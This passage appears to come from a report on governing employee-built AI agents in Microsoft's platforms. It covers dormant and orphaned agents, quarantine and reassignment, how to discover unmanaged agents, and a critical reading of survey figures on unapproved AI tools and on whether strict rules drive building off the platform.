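Microsoft's ready-made search for dormant agents flags published agents that nobody has used for 30 days. Other searches find drafts that nobody has changed for 30 days, actions that an agent never uses, and idle connections that hold a builder's credentials.

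A published agent still answers anyone who can reach it, even if nobody has used it for months. Suppose Maya builds an agent for a trade fair in May and connects it to the customer database with her own account. After the fair, she and her colleagues forget about it. In November, anyone who still has access to the agent can query the database with Maya's permissions. If the agent had 200 runs a day, somebody might notice strange answers, but nobody else would be using this one.

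The 30-day rule will also flag the invoice agent that the finance team uses once a quarter. A central team should therefore use the search results to find which owners to ask, and should not delete an agent just because it appears there.

Nobody can answer that question for an orphaned agent, whose owner has left the company or has a disabled account. An orphaned agent that uses a service account may run for years with outdated instructions. One that uses its builder's credentials may stop as soon as IT closes the builder's account. Bakker describes this second problem in employee-built apps, where the team loses the tool and recovering it can be expensive because the builder probably left no documentation.

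If 15% of staff leave each year, a company with 400 agents can expect 60 to lose their owner in the first year. After two years, about 111 agents would have no owner (400 × (1 − 0.85²)), assuming that each agent starts with one owner and nobody reassigns any. If a second person also knew each agent, the company would lose both people in the first year for only about nine agents (400 × 0.15²). This assumes that the two people leave independently, which won't be true if a whole team leaves at once.

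Microsoft's search for orphaned agents finds those whose owners' accounts are disabled. It won't flag an agent whose owner has moved from sales to HR and forgotten it, because her account is still active. The central team can find these agents by asking every owner once a year whether they still look after the agent, and treating silence as a no.

The admin centre has a view of agents without owners, covering several Microsoft tools and connected outside platforms. The view includes unpublished drafts only from Copilot Studio, so a draft in Agent Builder or SharePoint won't appear there.

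### Reassigning, blocking and quarantining

Once the central team finds such an agent, it has four main options. Microsoft describes three in its guide to the admin centre. The fourth, quarantine, is a separate function in Copilot Studio.

| Action | Effect | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reassign | The new owner can edit and delete the agent and open the files that the previous owner uploaded. The previous owner loses all access. | Works only for shared agents from Agent Builder and Copilot Studio |
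| Block | Nobody in the organisation can use the agent. | For agents from SharePoint or Microsoft Foundry, takes effect only in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat |
| Quarantine | Users and builders can still see the agent but can't use it. | Doesn't work on classic chatbots |
| Delete | The agent and its files disappear permanently. | In the admin centre, Microsoft describes this for Agent Builder agents |

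Reassigning an agent also gives the new owner access to its data. If an HR manager leaves and IT makes a support technician the owner of her agent, the technician can open any salary files she uploaded to it. Someone in HR should take over the agent, even if the technician would maintain it better.

Quarantine suits cases where the central team doesn't yet know whether an agent matters. Once an agent is quarantined, the team can investigate, fix the fault and release it with nothing lost. Microsoft provides an API with commands to quarantine an agent, release it and check its status. Whoever runs these commands must be a Global, AI or Power Platform administrator and must know the IDs of the agent and its environment.

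When a script quarantines an older "classic" chatbot, the interface returns a success message but the chatbot stays available. A script that quarantines 50 agents and counts successes would therefore report 50 even if six were classic chatbots that still answer questions. The central team should try using a few of the agents afterwards. It should also test whether quarantine stops an agent that runs on a schedule, since Microsoft describes only the effect on people using the agent.

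A team can also find out whether anyone needs an agent by quarantining it and waiting for complaints. The wait has to be longer than the longest gap between uses. Two weeks without complaints is fairly good evidence that nobody needs an agent people used to open every day, but almost no evidence about the quarterly invoice agent. If an agent's steps contain a password, the team also has to change the password, because quarantine doesn't stop anyone who has already copied it from using it.

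### What reveals an unmanaged agent

An unmanaged agent is built or run outside the managed platform. Suppose Ben in marketing pays for an agent service with his own card and connects it to his work mailbox. The platform's roles, environments and data policies don't apply to his agent, and the central team can't quarantine it there. The mail system still checks Ben's permissions, so the agent can open only what he can.

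People never use 96% of the permissions their companies give them, according to a finding by the data-security company Cyera reported in ITPro. An agent that inherits those permissions could use any of them, so removing the unused ones limits the harm from agents that nobody has found.

Central teams can look for unmanaged agents in three places.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
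| Network logs | Traffic from company devices to AI services | Phones and laptops that don't use the company's network, and personal accounts on a service the company also uses officially |
| Records of app permissions | Outside apps that staff have connected to their work accounts | Files that staff upload by hand, and new agents that reuse an old permission |
| Software on company devices | AI programs and agents installed there | Agents that run on a vendor's servers, and personal devices |

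Network discovery is a control that someone has to switch on. According to Virtualization Review's *License to Thrill... Meet Agent 365* (2026), a company can use Global Secure Access, Microsoft's service for securing employees' connections, to discover AI apps and agents on any device, but an administrator must first set it to forward the devices' internet traffic.

App permissions are the best way to find an agent like Ben's. When he connects it to his mailbox, he approves the app's access to his mail on a consent screen, and Entra records the app, the employee and what he allowed. An administrator can cut the agent off from the mailbox, wherever it runs, by withdrawing the permission. If Ben had instead exported 2,000 customer emails and uploaded the file, Entra would have no permission on record. The records also identify only the app, not each agent inside it. The agent in Zenity's attack,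 for example, reused an earlier permission, so no new entry would have appeared.

Software on devices is the newest of the three. In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) said that its registry would "soon" include shadow agents. On 1 May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview that uses Defender and Intune, its device management product, to find agents on company devices and in the cloud.

Comparing two sources gives a rough estimate of what both have missed. If one source finds n₁ people with unmanaged agents, another finds n₂, and m people appear in both, then

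total ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose network logs point to 60 people, app permissions point to 40, and 24 are on both lists. The estimated total is 100 people (60 × 40 ÷ 24), of whom the team has found 76. Biologists estimate fish populations this way. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. Here it probably does, because someone on a company laptop can appear on both lists, while someone on a private one is likely to appear on neither. The true total is therefore probably higher than 100.

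A company can find builders who don't appear in its logs by asking staff what they have built. Bakker proposes an "AI App Amnesty", in which staff hand useful tools over to IT, which takes responsibility for running them. Staff will come forward only if they expect to keep using the tool, so the company needs people to maintain the tools it collects.

### Two counts of unapproved tools

Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) reports that 52% of knowledge workers have used an AI tool for work without explicit approval from IT or security, and 24% do so regularly. Okta sells identity management software, including a product that discovers unapproved agents, and the report's first recommendation is to prioritize discovery.

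The research company Apprize360 ran the survey online in March 2026, with 492 knowledge workers and 292 executives in seven countries. Every worker had used AI for work in the previous three months, so 52% is too high for office staff in general. With 492 workers, chance could move the figure by about four points either way.

The 52% figure doesn't show how many people run unmanaged agents, because "unapproved" covers a wide range of use. Richard Wainwright, an adviser at Okta, told Raconteur that ChatGPT could count as unapproved at a firm that has a Claude subscription. Someone there who once asked ChatGPT to shorten a paragraph would then be counted in the 52%, along with someone like Ben.

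Okta also reports that 54% of those who use unapproved tools have shared internal messages and emails with AI, and 45% have shared HR-related information. But Okta asked what they had shared with any AI tool or agent in the past six months, so some may have put this information into a tool their company had approved.

Nine in ten executives in the survey were confident they could see which AI tools their organisation used. In a later Okta survey, according to Cybersecurity Dive, only 47% of companies said they knew all the AI agents on their networks, and 46% said they controlled those agents' access to company data. The questions differ, and knowing every agent is a much stricter test than being confident of seeing which tools are in use.

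Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the Israeli security company RedAccess found 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, tools for building or hosting software without much technical skill. About 5,000 of them (1.3%) contained sensitive corporate data. The researchers said some of the tools made new apps public unless the builder changed the setting.

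Axios checked several of the exposed apps itself. One listed active clinical trials at a health company, and another showed a Brazilian bank's internal financial information. These checks confirm that such leaks happen, but not the total of 5,000, and Axios doesn't explain how RedAccess decided which data was sensitive. Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* (2026) repeats the count from RedAccess's interviews, so it isn't independent confirmation.

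Lovable and Base44 objected that RedAccess hadn't given them the addresses they needed to investigate, and Base44 said two of the apps were public because their owners wanted them to be. Replit's chief executive said RedAccess had given the company only 24 hours before going to the press. RedAccess found the apps while researching unapproved AI use for its customers, so it gains when companies worry about the problem.

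Most of the 380,000 assets also aren't employee-built agents. They include personal projects, such as a couple's plan for a holiday in Belgium, and probably many apps without an agent. An agent that reads a mailbox through a personal account has no public web page, so a search like RedAccess's wouldn't find it. The count is better evidence of what happens when people without security training choose the settings, which the help-desk agent also shows.

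### Whether strict rules push building off the platform

A central team that reads these figures may want to tighten its rules. Many vendors and consultants argue that this backfires:

- Employees build agents because it saves them work, and they will still want to after the rules change.
- Strict rules make the managed platform slower to use and less useful.
- An outside service costs little and needs nobody's approval.
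- Some builders will therefore move outside, where the central team has few controls and almost no records.
- If enough of them move, strict rules leave the company with more risk than looser ones.

Google Cloud argues that banning agents outright drives them off the corporate network, where companies can't see them, ITWeb reports. Google sells AI agents to companies, and the consultancy that backs the argument in the article is a Google partner.

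AWS's interviews with executives are better evidence. Help Net Security reports that some of their organisations still apply review processes designed for six-month IT programmes to work that takes days. If a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking, and AWS says the policy is then "pushing it underground". Okta's survey of employees gives some support. Of those who use unapproved tools, 57% said the approval process was too slow or difficult, and 49% said the approved tools didn't meet their needs.

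AWS's interviews are fair evidence of a motive, but they don't show how many teams stopped asking or how many agents they then built elsewhere. AWS also sells AI services, and slow reviews delay its sales.

Other answers to Okta's survey point to causes that quicker reviews wouldn't remove. Of the same group, 80% said using their own account was easier, and 78% said their team considered it normal. An employee who already has a personal account open will find it easier to use than almost any approved tool. People may also prefer to blame a rule when they explain why they broke it.

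Unapproved use also continues where employers provide tools. Chris Sedore, chief information officer at Boston University, estimates that 40 to 50% of people there use AI at least weekly, some in systems the university provides and "some of it going rogue". He doesn't say how much is in each group. Okta found that 32% of German workers and 31% of French workers had used unapproved tools, against 67% in the US. If German and French employers have stricter rules, these lower rates count against the argument, but Okta doesn't report how strict employers are, and the German figure may rest on only about 50 people.

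Even if strict rules do push some builders outside, the company may still be safer overall. Say that n people want to build agents. Under loose rules, each agent causes an incident in a given year with probability a. Under strict rules the probability falls to b on the platform, but a share g of the builders give up and a share s move outside, where the probability is u. Then

incidents under loose rules = n × a

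incidents under strict rules = n × ((1 − g − s) × b + s × u)

With invented values of n = 400, a = 2%, b = 0.5%, g = 20% and u = 6%, loose rules lead to 8 incidents a year. Strict rules lead to fewer unless more than 29% of the builders move outside. If outside agents cause incidents at a rate of 3% instead of 6%, the threshold rises to 64%. The result therefore depends on how many people move outside and how much more often their agents cause incidents there, and AWS and Okta measure neither. The calculation also leaves out the useful agents that the people who gave up would have built.

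"Strict" can mean slow or restrictive, and AWS's evidence is about slowness. A rule that an agent may email only approved domains is restrictive but keeps nobody waiting. A company could keep such limits and still cut its review time from a month to two days. This would bring many builders back if they mostly leave because of the wait, but not if they leave because the approved tools can't do what they need.

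A large company could run an experiment to test whether slow approval leads employees to build agents outside the platform. It would randomly choose 20 of 40 departments to get an answer on new agents within two days and keep the month-long wait in the other 20, with the same limits on connectors in both groups. It would count the people with unmanaged agents in each group before the change and six months after, using app permissions and also an anonymous survey, because builders in the slow departments might have become better at hiding their agents. If the number per 100 staff rises from 10 to 14 in the slow departments and falls from 10 to 9 in the fast ones, the difference due to waiting is about 5 per 100. A second trial could vary the limits and keep the waiting time the same.

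A single company will probably have too few incidents to compare unmanaged agents with those on its own platform. It could instead check what share of the unmanaged agents it finds can read customer or salary data, and compare that with the share on its platform.
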